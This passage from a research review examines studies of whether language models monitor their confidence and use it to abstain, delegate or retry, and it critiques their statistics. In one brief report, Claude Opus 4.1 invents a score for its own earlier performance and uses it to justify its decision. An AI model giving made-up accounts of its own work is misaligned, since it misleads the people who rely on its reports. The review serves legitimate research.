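Some methods that avoid relying on models' stated confidence have their own problems. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) used token probabilities to measure confidence and at first compared models by dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′. But *d*′ requires a choice between two options, and the questions were open-ended. Adapting them to that format meant calculating both numbers from the same table of correctness and confidence, so the ratio had to be close to 1. The revised version uses a different measure.

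A way to change a model's criterion without changing its monitoring would also be useful. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, is a poor substitute for changing the penalty for errors. In tests of three models, Cacioli (2026) found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that temperature altered discrimination as well as the criterion. Temperature can also change the answer itself.

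### Asking for a hint

In the battery's sixth task, a model chooses whether to answer a question directly, ask for a hint or decline. A right answer earns 1 point without a hint and 0.5 with one, while declining earns 0.25. This scoring often makes answering directly the best choice, so models that nearly always do so may still be able to regulate themselves.

Suppose that wrong answers earn nothing. If a hint guarantees a right answer, asking for one is worth 0.5, so a model should answer directly whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If a hint leads to a right answer only 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.4 and the threshold falls to 40%. Declining is best only if the model's chance of being right is below 25% without a hint and below 50% with one.

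A model asked for the chemical formula for water should answer without asking for help. If it gets most questions like this right, the fact that it never asks for help isn't evidence that it ignores its doubts. The informative questions are those it has a less than even chance of answering correctly on its own, and an accurate model will have few of them.

The grading was also too unreliable to support a comparison. The program looked for matching text, so it marked "H₂O" wrong when the official answer was "H2O". Cacioli found that 83 of the 168 answers marked wrong were right and differed only in notation. The models had sensibly kept 80 of those 83, but the grading made it look as if they kept answers whether or not they were right.

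Cacioli has withdrawn an earlier claim that in 12 of the 20 models, the results for withdrawing answers conflicted with those for deciding whether to seek help. The answers must first be regraded. If the claim holds up, it would be evidence that a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

### Handing a question to a teammate

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) gave models a clearer reason to use their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right as possible for the team.

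The best criterion for answering is the teammate's accuracy. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, delegating a question yields 0.6 right answers on average, so the model should answer only when it is more than 60% likely to be right. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. The model and the teammate would each score 60% alone, but the team would score 75% if the model answered the first half and delegated the second.

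Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions covering obscure facts and graduate-level science. Each model first answered the questions alone, then played a game in which it could delegate them to a teammate. If its decisions reflected its confidence, it should have delegated the questions it had got wrong more often than those it had got right.

Many models' decisions to answer tracked whether they had earlier got the question right, but only weakly. After Ackerman accounted for surface features such as topic, length and difficulty for humans, the correlation was never above .3. It was generally higher for more recent models.

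Whether a model answered a question correctly earlier is an imperfect measure of its confidence, because a model may be sure of a wrong answer. For some models, Ackerman could also measure entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability widely over the answer options. Entropy predicted delegation better, with correlations of up to nearly .5. The output probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers only moderately well, with discrimination between 50% and 75%, which partly explains why delegation tracked errors weakly.

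When models chose to answer a question in the game, their answer differed from the one they gave in the earlier test nearly 30% of the time, so their confidence may also have changed in between. Several models also delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they did better than average on them. Nearly 30% of the cues that reliably predicted delegation were misleading in this way.

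Most models delegated more when the teammate was more accurate, which is how a report criterion should move. But OpenAI's models were reliably biased towards answering in 15 of 16 comparisons, and some models rarely delegated even to a teammate that had got everything right. Grok 3 was biased towards delegating. It passed one question to a teammate that had got only five of 50 right, then added the answer it would have given, which was the same answer it had given a probability of 74% before the game.

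Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its confidence well enough for the team to do better than either member alone. The team beat its better member by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. The game is fairly good evidence that confidence-related information affects some models' decisions, but also that these models leave much of it unused.

The link with entropy may have a mechanical explanation. The letter for delegating shares probability with the answers, so when no single answer has much probability, that letter can be the most probable output even if nothing in the network evaluates the model's uncertainty. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate. The link became weaker but generally remained.

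Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. Their ratings were usually more closely related to how hard a question looked, and less closely related to entropy, than their decisions in the game were. A model's decisions may therefore be a better guide to its uncertainty than its stated confidence. Its explanations can be an even worse guide than its stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.1, which received no feedback on its earlier answers, sometimes invented a score for itself and used it to justify its decision.

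### Giving a different answer

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is given a question it has already answered, but not the answer it gave. The prompt says that answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and tells the model to choose another. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would normally answer and avoid it, but it doesn't have to detect an error.

Rewording a prompt can by itself change a model's answer, so Ackerman compared prompts stating that the model's earlier answer was wrong with prompts stating that it had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when they were told they were wrong, but the increase was at most about half of what perfect knowledge of their own answers would have produced.

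A model could also change its answers by guessing at random or by picking an implausible option. Ackerman tested these explanations by checking which new answers the models chose. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that couldn't be explained in such ways on both sets of multiple-choice questions. They tended to switch to what had been their second choice.

Models' ability to predict their own answers seems to differ from their ability to use confidence. Models that did well in the game testing one ability didn't necessarily do well in the game testing the other, and a model could predict its answer perfectly without having any idea whether it was right.

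### Doubt added to a solution

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether models notice a mistake as they make it, and whether they respond to doubt introduced from outside. Four fairly small models solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they stated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far.

The study examined 2,017 solutions containing an error, all to problems that the model solved only some of the time. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first wrong step without seeing the confidence ratings. Theron checked 30 of its judgments by hand and agreed exactly with 28.

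At the first error, average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence fell by at least ten points at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at less than 2% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also fell that much at 4.1% of comparable sound steps. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence distinguished sound steps from off-track ones 50% to 56.1% of the time. Assuming that later steps were more likely to be off track worked much better, at about 69% to 74%.

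Theron then cut off each selected solution just after its first wrong step, replaced the confidence ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron also did this with error-free solutions to test what happened when the low rating was unjustified.

| Model | Confidence at first error | Errors corrected after "95%" | Errors corrected after "10%" | Sound solutions still right after "95%" | Sound solutions still right after "10%" |
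|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.1% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 14.7B | 99.9% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The lower rating increased corrections by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, although it did not identify what was wrong. The figure for Phi-4 is the least precise because it comes from only 25 incorrect solutions.

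The same doubt also damaged sound solutions. When Llama was also instructed to re-examine earlier steps if confidence fell below 50%, it used words suggesting a correction in 92.3% of continuations from wrong steps and 91.7% of those from sound ones. The number in the text made it reconsider whether or not there was a mistake. Under this instruction, the share of its sound solutions that stayed right was 22.8 percentage points lower when the text expressed doubt.

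Adding doubt therefore helps only if enough of the warnings are justified. Without the extra instruction, a justified warning raised Llama's chance of a right answer by 10.2 percentage points, and a false alarm lowered it by 13.0. Llama therefore breaks even when 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the warnings are justified. The break-even point is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

This looks like control without monitoring. The models' stated confidence barely predicted their errors, yet their next steps changed when Theron supplied a warning. The poor selectivity is consistent with this, because control can follow a false signal, as it did with Koriat and Goldsmith's misleading questions.

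But Theron supplied that assessment in the text, so the result doesn't show that the models use doubts of their own. A model may continue differently after "10%" because people who write that they are unsure often go on to revise their work. A flat stated rating also doesn't prove that the models had no sign of the error. Theron didn't compare the ratings with token probabilities, or ask the models to check the finished steps in a separate conversation, where they might have noticed more. The models were also small and not trained for long reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

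## Experiments that change the stakes, the instructions or who decides

As with Carla, raising the penalty for wrong answers can help show whether a model that answers nearly everything has a low criterion or doesn't use its confidence. Some recent experiments do this, while others change the wording of the instructions or have an outside program decide whether to answer.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

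Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess partly because tests reward guessing. The usual test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". The best confidence criterion for answering is then zero, as it is for a person who isn't penalized for errors.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test and each answers 60 correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, the first model guesses and gets four right, scoring 64, while the second answers "I don't know" and scores 60. The first ranks higher despite giving 36 wrong answers, and developers who choose models by such scores will prefer it.

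Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to state a threshold, *t*, in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives the scoring rule as 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for an abstention. A model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. With *t* at .75, the scoring is the same as in Ben's quiz, but on a different scale. The guesser still scores 64, while the model that abstains on 40 questions scores 60 + 40 × .75 = 90.

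If Kalai and colleagues are right, models over-answer largely because their criterion for answering is too low, and they might stop once the scoring changes. But training that never rewards abstention also gives a model no incentive to learn to compare its confidence with any criterion. Such training could produce a model that raises its criterion when asked, or one that never learned to withhold answers it doubts, and either would answer too much on ordinary tests. In Kalai and colleagues' case study, four leading models abstained more as the threshold *t* rose, which suggests that they had a criterion they could adjust. At thresholds of .75 and .9, however, all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

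### Reasoning models and flawed questions

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers. This training could strengthen the habit of always answering. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested models on questions that have no proper answer and concluded that reasoning models fail on them (*AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*, 2025).

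Newer results are mixed. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, gave 16 models 110 tasks with a flawed premise and counted how many each model flagged. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged none and DeepSeek-R1 flagged 13%, while 13 of the 16 models flagged more than 80%. Those two are reasoning models, but so is gpt-oss-120b, which flagged every one. (The count ignores false alarms, so a model that objected to every task would also get a perfect score.)

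Noticing that a question is faulty also differs from doubting one's own answer to a good question. In another of Wang's experiments, DeepSeek-R1 was least likely to attempt and fail tasks in its weak areas.

Abstentions by reasoning models are difficult even to count. Moon graded replies from one such model, OLMo 3 RL-Zero General, in two ways. A grader that judged the content of the whole reply counted 20% as abstentions, but a rule that looked for a phrase such as "I abstain" in the first sentence counted 1%.

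Rewarding abstention during training doesn't reliably teach models when to abstain. Moon cites one study in which models trained with thresholds in the prompt still ignored them, and another in which training with abstention as an option could produce models that always abstained.

### Announcing a payoff for "I don't know"

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve abstention with a prompt alone. They asked the model for its confidence and told it the payoffs, which were +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". These payoffs make 70% confidence the best criterion for answering. The prompt also listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they had the model give its best guess so they could see what it had withheld.

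PopQA is a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. Without these instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. It withheld 64% of its wrong candidate answers and 19% of its right ones, a withdrawal difference of about 44 points.

Removing one part of the prompt at a time gave these results:

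| Prompt | Coverage | Share of given answers that are wrong | Withdrawal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% | 44 points |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 33 points |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 38 points |
| Without asking for confidence | 25% | 26% | 30 points |

Zong and colleagues interpret the larger withdrawal difference as better targeting. A change of criterion could also produce it, as it did for Ben, whose confidence stayed the same. When the researchers plotted GPT-5 mini's error rate against its abstention rate, the results for all their prompts fell close to one curve, as they would if the criterion moved while discrimination stayed the same. So the prompt may have made the model more cautious without making it better at recognising its errors, which fits the argument about grading.

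GPT-5 mini was far more willing to answer when it also had to state its confidence. Koriat and Goldsmith found the opposite in people, who were stricter about which answers they gave after rating their confidence in them.

The model did not calculate its criterion from the payoffs, though. Zong and colleagues multiplied one payoff at a time by 100, using the prompt without the principles. The earlier formula gives the best criterion in each case.

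| Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Best criterion | Wrong candidates withheld | Right candidates withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% |

A penalty 100 times as large had almost no effect on GPT-5 mini, whereas Koriat and Goldsmith's participants became much stricter about which answers they gave under a tenfold penalty. The model responded much more to the reward for "I don't know", but it kept answering many questions even when that reward was 40 times what a right answer could earn.

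A simple cutoff on stated confidence, applied afterwards at the same coverage as the full prompt, gave GPT-5 mini a withdrawal difference of 48 points, slightly better than the model's own decisions. The models' own decisions did better than the cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (38 points against 33) and much better for Llama 3 8B (49 against 28). Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over the cutoff, but this averages an 8% loss, a 16% gain and a 78% gain, so it comes mostly from Llama.

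They also found that GPT-5 mini gave low confidence ratings, often around 30%, to most of the guesses it had withheld. Monitoring therefore seems to have guided control. However, the model rated those guesses after it had said "I don't know", and it may have chosen low numbers to be consistent with that.

### Moving the stated threshold

Moon tested whether models follow a threshold once they clearly have permission to abstain. The main tests used four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 versions saved at different stages of training. The models answered 500 short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with the threshold at .5, .75 or .9. Some prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

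At a threshold of .75, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from .5 to .9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The table gives abstention rates for some of the models, including two larger ones that Moon tested separately.

| Model | Without the line, threshold .5 | Without the line, threshold .9 | With the line, threshold .5 | With the line, threshold .9 |
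|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but this can't explain the results for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, or why abstention fell by an average of 5.5 points when the prompt lacked the extra line. That line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

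A high abstention rate therefore isn't evidence that a model is following a threshold. With his ten candidates, Ben should give six answers at a threshold of .5 and two at .9. Suppose a model in his place gives only one answer at each threshold. At .9 it seems to be following the threshold, but it is abstaining because the instructions allow it to, regardless of the threshold. A test that uses only one threshold can't reveal this. A model may also abstain the right number of times but on the wrong questions.

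Moon also looked for questions that a model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one. If the model's belief about its answer stays the same, no single probability of being right can justify both decisions. Without the extra line, models made these inconsistent decisions on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40%. Moon cautions that the stated threshold might change a model's belief about its answer, and that some close decisions may flip by chance.

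With the extra line, such reversals were rare. If a model's confidence were below 50% for nearly all its answers, it would behave this way while following the rule perfectly. The fault would then be in its monitoring, which would greatly underestimate its accuracy.

To see what better use of the models' self-assessment would achieve, Moon asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct. Moon then used questions with known answers to convert the probability of that reply into a chance that the original answer was right. An outside program that applied the threshold to this chance gave 46% of the answers at .5, 17% at .75 and 4% at .9. With the extra line, the models themselves gave between 7% and 9% at every threshold.

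The program scored clearly better than the models at a threshold of .5, but its advantage was uncertain at .75 and tiny at .9. The program also depended on setting the conversion with suitable questions. When Moon set it using TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of .75, the program scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

The models chose fairly well which few questions to answer. Between 81% and 84% of their answers were right, compared with about 47% when they had to answer every question. Moon found no clear evidence that the outside self-assessment would have picked a better set of the same size. The models' decisions therefore seem to reflect something related to how likely they are to be wrong, but instructions hardly change their criterion for answering.

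In another test, Moon told the model the probability that its answer was correct, as well as the threshold. The prompt showed the model its own answer and asked whether to give it. A model told that the probability was 70% should give the answer at a threshold of .5 and withhold it at .9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged .037. The average rose to .182 when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question.

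This is stronger evidence of a fault in control, because the models didn't have to assess anything. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, another of the four, weighted their own opinion of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability, which complicates the test. OLMo 3 relied mainly on the stated probability but still adjusted too little to the threshold. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did much better, scoring .46 and .31, yet the threshold barely changed how often they abstained on real questions. So a model may be able to apply a rule to numbers in a prompt without applying it to its own uncertainty.

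Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of .5 and .9. The model then answered 17% of questions at .3 and 31% at .5, although a lower threshold should produce more answers. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, and the model answered 64% at .3, 27% at .5 and 5% at .75. But when an instruction to keep replies short was added, that model went back to answering most questions (93%). It had apparently learned to abstain in response to a particular form of prompt.

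Moon's results may seem to conflict with those of Zong and colleagues, because *t* is a reward for abstaining and GPT-5 mini responded to such rewards. Moon suggests that whether abstention is rewarded at all may matter more than the size of the reward. Model size may also matter. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more as an instructed threshold rose, as did the four models in Kalai and colleagues' case study.

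### Letting a router decide

Wang went further and took the decision away from the model. The experiment used 597 tasks, each with two parts that required different skills. For each part, a model could usually do the work itself, use a tool or pass the work on. Wang had already measured every model's accuracy in eight subject areas, and counted an area as weak if the model scored below its own median there. A confident failure was a part in a weak area that the model did by itself and got wrong.

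| Condition | Confident failures, as a share of parts in weak areas |
|---|---|
| The model receives no information about its accuracy | .600 |
| The model sees its own scores | .605 |
| The model sees its scores and instructions to act on them | .514 |
| An outside program, or router, uses the scores to decide | .143 |

Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control rather than monitoring, because models with access to their scores still went ahead with the work. But handing work off never counts as a confident failure, so the measure favours systems that hand off the most. In a related comparison, a router that handed off every part in a weak area reduced confident failures to zero. It would have done so even if the models had been able to identify every wrong answer.

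The router also passed on a lot of work unnecessarily, since the models would have correctly done 38.7% of what it passed on. In Wang's figures for 11 of the models, the router passed on 54% of all parts, and the models got 54% of the remaining parts wrong. That is a modest improvement on the 64% they got wrong when they chose for themselves what to attempt.

Whether passing work on helps depends on who receives it. In one check, the people and tools that took over were right about half the time, and overall success rose from 37% to 47%. Passing on the same amount of work at random would have raised it to about 44%, because those people and tools were more accurate than the models.

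The router used measured accuracy, not the models' own confidence, so its success doesn't show that the models had useful doubts and ignored them. Wang tested confidence separately, using an outside rule that passed on the 48.4% of parts with the lowest confidence. This reduced confident failures by 49.8%, but choosing the same number of parts at random would have reduced them by about 48.4%. Confidence was therefore almost useless for finding errors on these tasks, which suggests a problem with monitoring.

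Wang's main measure of self-knowledge can't settle the matter either. It is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet on its answers and its accuracy when it answers normally. Wang treats the positive values for all 16 models as a sign of overconfidence, but an absolute difference can't be negative, and neither accuracy score measures the model's confidence.

This measure did not predict confident failures once Wang took accuracy into account (a correlation of −.044). Wang takes this to mean that better self-knowledge isn't the solution, but it shows only that this particular measure doesn't predict failure. Wang also combines the measure with the failure rate in an index, and reads negative values as a sign that a model knows better than it acts. Yet the index becomes more negative as confident failures become rarer.

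There are other possible reasons why seeing their scores didn't help. A score for a whole subject area doesn't tell a model which of its answers there are wrong, and the model may not know how much accuracy is enough. Telling models to act on their scores reduced confident failures by about nine points, so they did use the scores to some extent. (Twenty people who tried the tasks had no confident failures, but they also got nearly all of Wang's earlier questions right, so they had little reason to pass anything on.)

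The size of the router's effect is also uncertain. Wang usually reports a 76% reduction, from .600 to .143, but a table comparing MIRROR with other benchmarks lists 62%. The lower figure matches a fall from 562 to 214 failures per 1,000 tasks, reported elsewhere in the paper.

The reduction was about 60% in each of the two task formats that had a router. The third format had no router, and its failure rate was about 70%. If Wang included that format in the starting average but not in the final one, the 76% figure is inflated. Other definitions of a weak area gave reductions of 53% to 61%, so about 60% is a safer estimate.

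### Retrying when the model doubts itself

Applying an outside rule to a model's own ratings tests more directly whether the model has useful information that it fails to use. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate their chance of success on 100 problems, before and after solving each one. They call the later rating a "judgment of learning", but this report calls it a confidence judgment.

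Both ratings generally predicted success, but they did not consistently predict how long the models reasoned. Anthropic's models often reasoned less when they were confident, as one would expect if they were acting on their ratings. Several openly available models instead reasoned more when they were confident.

Reasoning length is a rough measure of control, because a sensible solver may spend little time on a problem that seems hopeless. The later rating may also depend on how much reasoning the problem took, just as people's predictions of recall depend on how long they studied. This evidence therefore doesn't fully support the title's claim that models do not act on what they know, especially for Anthropic's models.

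Cao and colleagues then built a control system around Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the nine models whose ratings passed all the study's tests of discrimination and calibration. After each attempt, a small classifier used the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or try again, up to four attempts. For each new attempt, the model received the earlier answers, their ratings and the reasons for those ratings, but not the earlier reasoning. If there were several attempts, a separate judging step chose one without access to the ratings.

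For example, Sonnet 4.6 was asked in which present-day Vietnamese province a Ming general suffered his first major defeat. It gave low ratings before and after its first attempt. It named a different province in each of its four attempts, and the judging step picked the right one.

Cao and colleagues tested the system on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning. It raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%, but it also used more computation than a single attempt. The table compares it with other ways of using extra computation on the same model.

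| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Longer reasoning in one attempt | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Criticising and revising the answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, with a separate model scoring them | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, with a language model combining them | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Retrying according to self-ratings | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

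Making four attempts and combining them well produced about five of the 8.6 points without any self-ratings. The ratings account for at most the other three or so. Some of that remaining gain may come instead from showing the model the earlier answers and the concerns about them before each new attempt, or from the different final judging step.

A smaller test on 100 problems compared the full system, which used the rating-based rule, with random retries that used the same average number of attempts. Accuracy was 44.0% with a single attempt, 45.7% with random retries and 47.0% with the full system. The full system's lead over random retries was little more than one problem in 100, and its uncertainty range ran from 37% to 57%, so this test can't show whether the ratings helped.

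The larger results provide better evidence that the ratings helped identify problems where another attempt was worthwhile. On the science problems, the system got 60% right with an average of only 1.4 attempts, while combining four attempts on every problem got 57%. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where Sonnet 4.6 gave low confidence ratings after the first attempt, but fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, where its ratings were high. The ratings seem to have directed extra attempts to the right problems, which saved money even if it added only a few points of accuracy.

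The comparison still doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 failed to control itself. During a single attempt, it couldn't start several fresh ones and send them to a separate judge, so it may have used its uncertainty well given the options it had. A fairer test would let the model choose between stopping and retrying on the same terms as the outside rule, then compare their decisions.

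## Evidence from inside the models

Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of its own answers were useful to an outside program, but this doesn't show whether the model itself used the same information. With some models, researchers can test this more directly by looking for signs of uncertainty in the output probabilities or activations, altering the activations, and seeing whether the model abstains more or less often.

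In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) concluded that models use confidence to decide when to abstain. Other researchers have concluded that models contain relevant information but fail to act on it. Both conclusions are less certain than the papers' titles suggest.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

Kumaran's team tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 80B and a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters on 1,000 factual questions. In the first of four phases, the models had to choose one of four answers. The researchers measured each model's confidence as the output probability of its chosen answer, after rescaling the probabilities to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions.

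The second phase repeated the same questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. The confidence measurements came from the first phase, so the option to abstain couldn't have influenced them.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. An extra ten points of confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than a question's difficulty, its subject or its similarity to text on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was 77%, which Kumaran and colleagues interpret as its implicit threshold, or report criterion. The other models showed the same pattern, with criteria ranging from 38% for Gemma to 74% for DeepSeek.

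The 77% figure is uncertain, because the published coefficients for a simpler analysis that used confidence as the only predictor imply a criterion of about 56%. GPT-4o's decisions also follow the criterion only loosely. On the 77% estimate, it would abstain about 73% of the time when it was 57% confident, and about 27% of the time when it was 97% confident. The decisions of Koriat and Goldsmith's participants followed a threshold much more closely.

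Abstaining also raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. The table compares this with other ways of selecting the same number of answers.

| How GPT-4o chooses which 43.4% of its answers to give | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.7% |
| As it actually did | 69.1% |
| Its most confident answers, if discrimination is 74.6% | about 82% |
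| Its most confident answers, if discrimination is 90% | about 94% |

The last two rows are estimates that assume the two overlapping bell curves Higham's data favoured. Kumaran and colleagues report a discrimination of 90% (an AUROC of .90) for the questions they used to rescale the probabilities, but 74.6% for the 1,000 questions in the main test. Even with the lower figure, GPT-4o could have gained about 18 percentage points by withholding its least confident answers, but it gained 5.4.

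Assuming its candidate answers stayed the same between the two phases, GPT-4o withheld 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones. If it had used its confidence ideally while answering the same share of questions, it would have withheld about 78% of the wrong answers and 44% of the right ones. DeepSeek abstained on 82% of questions and raised its accuracy from 67.7% to 76.7%. Ideal use of its confidence would have raised its accuracy to about 86%, so it achieved about half of the possible gain.

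Some of the shortfall may come from the test itself. GPT-4o's preferred answer changed on 18% of the questions once it could abstain, so its earlier confidence is an imperfect measure of its later confidence. The false warning may also have led it to withhold answers because none of the options looked clearly right. Still, confidence seems to have influenced GPT-4o's decisions but fallen far short of determining them. The model is closer to the version of Ana that answers at random than to the one that follows her confidence.

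### What the change in activations moved

The second phase shows only that confidence predicts abstention. To test whether it causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B in a third phase. They first compared its activations on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with its activations on 25 where it favoured one only slightly. They then shifted its activations towards one pattern or the other on 500 other questions.

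Without any shift, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% under the strongest shift towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence.

The shift affected abstention, but perhaps not by changing Gemma's confidence in its answers. In the strong-preference group, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 64% and the option to abstain 12%. In the other group, the figures were 29% and 27%. Because the groups differed in both probabilities, the shift may have acted directly on the preference for abstaining, or even on the tendency to print "5", the number that always stood for that option.

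The researchers used activations from questions with an option to abstain because they wanted to capture the confidence involved in that decision. But this makes it hard to separate confidence from a preference for answering or abstaining.

They also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated that 67.1% of the effect passed through a change in confidence and 26.2% through a change in the rule connecting confidence to abstention. However, they measured the change in confidence as the change in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. An effect on abstention was therefore almost bound to pass through that gap, whatever caused the gap to change.

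A fairer test would derive the shift from activations in the first phase, when Gemma couldn't abstain. If that shift raised Gemma's confidence and later made it answer more often, a preference for option 5 would be a much less likely explanation.

The third phase also suggests that Gemma was not very selective. As the shift raised coverage from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on the answers given fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If Gemma still gave all the answers it had given at the lower coverage, about 51% of the additional ones were right, which makes them only slightly less accurate than the original answers.

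### Following a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, the models were prompted to estimate silently how likely they were to be right. They were to answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold and otherwise choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing adviser. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose from 0% to 100%. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the model's earlier confidence had effects of similar size on abstention.

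Moon's models, by contrast, barely responded to the threshold in a stated scoring rule. One possible reason is that Moon's prompt gave the points for each outcome and left the models to work out when to answer, whereas Kumaran and colleagues stated the decision rule directly. A model might follow "answer only if you are more than 90% confident" without being able to derive that rule from a reward of 0.9 for abstaining. Moon's main models were also much smaller, and the thresholds ran only from .5 to .9. Kumaran and colleagues' wider range included extremes, where a model can respond to the threshold just by roughly distinguishing high numbers from low ones.

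The larger models did not follow the threshold precisely either. A model that is 80% confident should answer whenever the threshold is below 80%. According to the rule that best fits GPT-4o's decisions, it would abstain half the time at that confidence when the threshold was 46%. For DeepSeek, the equivalent threshold was about 76%, which is close to correct. But DeepSeek's decisions changed only gradually with the threshold. At 80% confidence, its chance of abstaining would rise from about 34% at a threshold of 50% to about 65% at a threshold of 100%.

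Stricter thresholds should make the remaining answers much more accurate, but each ten-point increase raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The choice of models and prompts makes the results look more general than they are. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B from their analyses because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase, but a model that nearly always answers is the kind whose behaviour needs explaining. Its confidence may have been as informative as GPT-4o's, with either a very low criterion for answering or no link between confidence and the decision to answer, but the analyses don't test this.

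Gemma also abstained very little under the original wording of the fourth phase, and the threshold had no reliable effect on how often it did. The researchers therefore tried 20 rewordings and chose the one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so the effect was not limited to the chosen prompt. Still, Gemma's ability to follow a threshold depended heavily on the wording of the request.

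### Stated confidence as a separate predictor

After the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues also showed the models each question again with their own answer and had them rate how likely the answer was to be right, using ten descriptions from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This verbal confidence identified errors poorly, with discrimination of 53% to 60%, compared with 63% to 75% for output-probability confidence. It still helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for output-probability confidence and features of the question. Output-probability confidence also added information that verbal confidence lacked.

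This bears on whether the models' confidence is first-order, coming from the same evidence as the answer, or second-order, coming from a partly separate evaluation. If abstention depended only on the evidence behind the answer, verbal confidence would add nothing to a perfect measure of that evidence. Verbal confidence did add something, which suggests that a separate evaluation also influences the decision.

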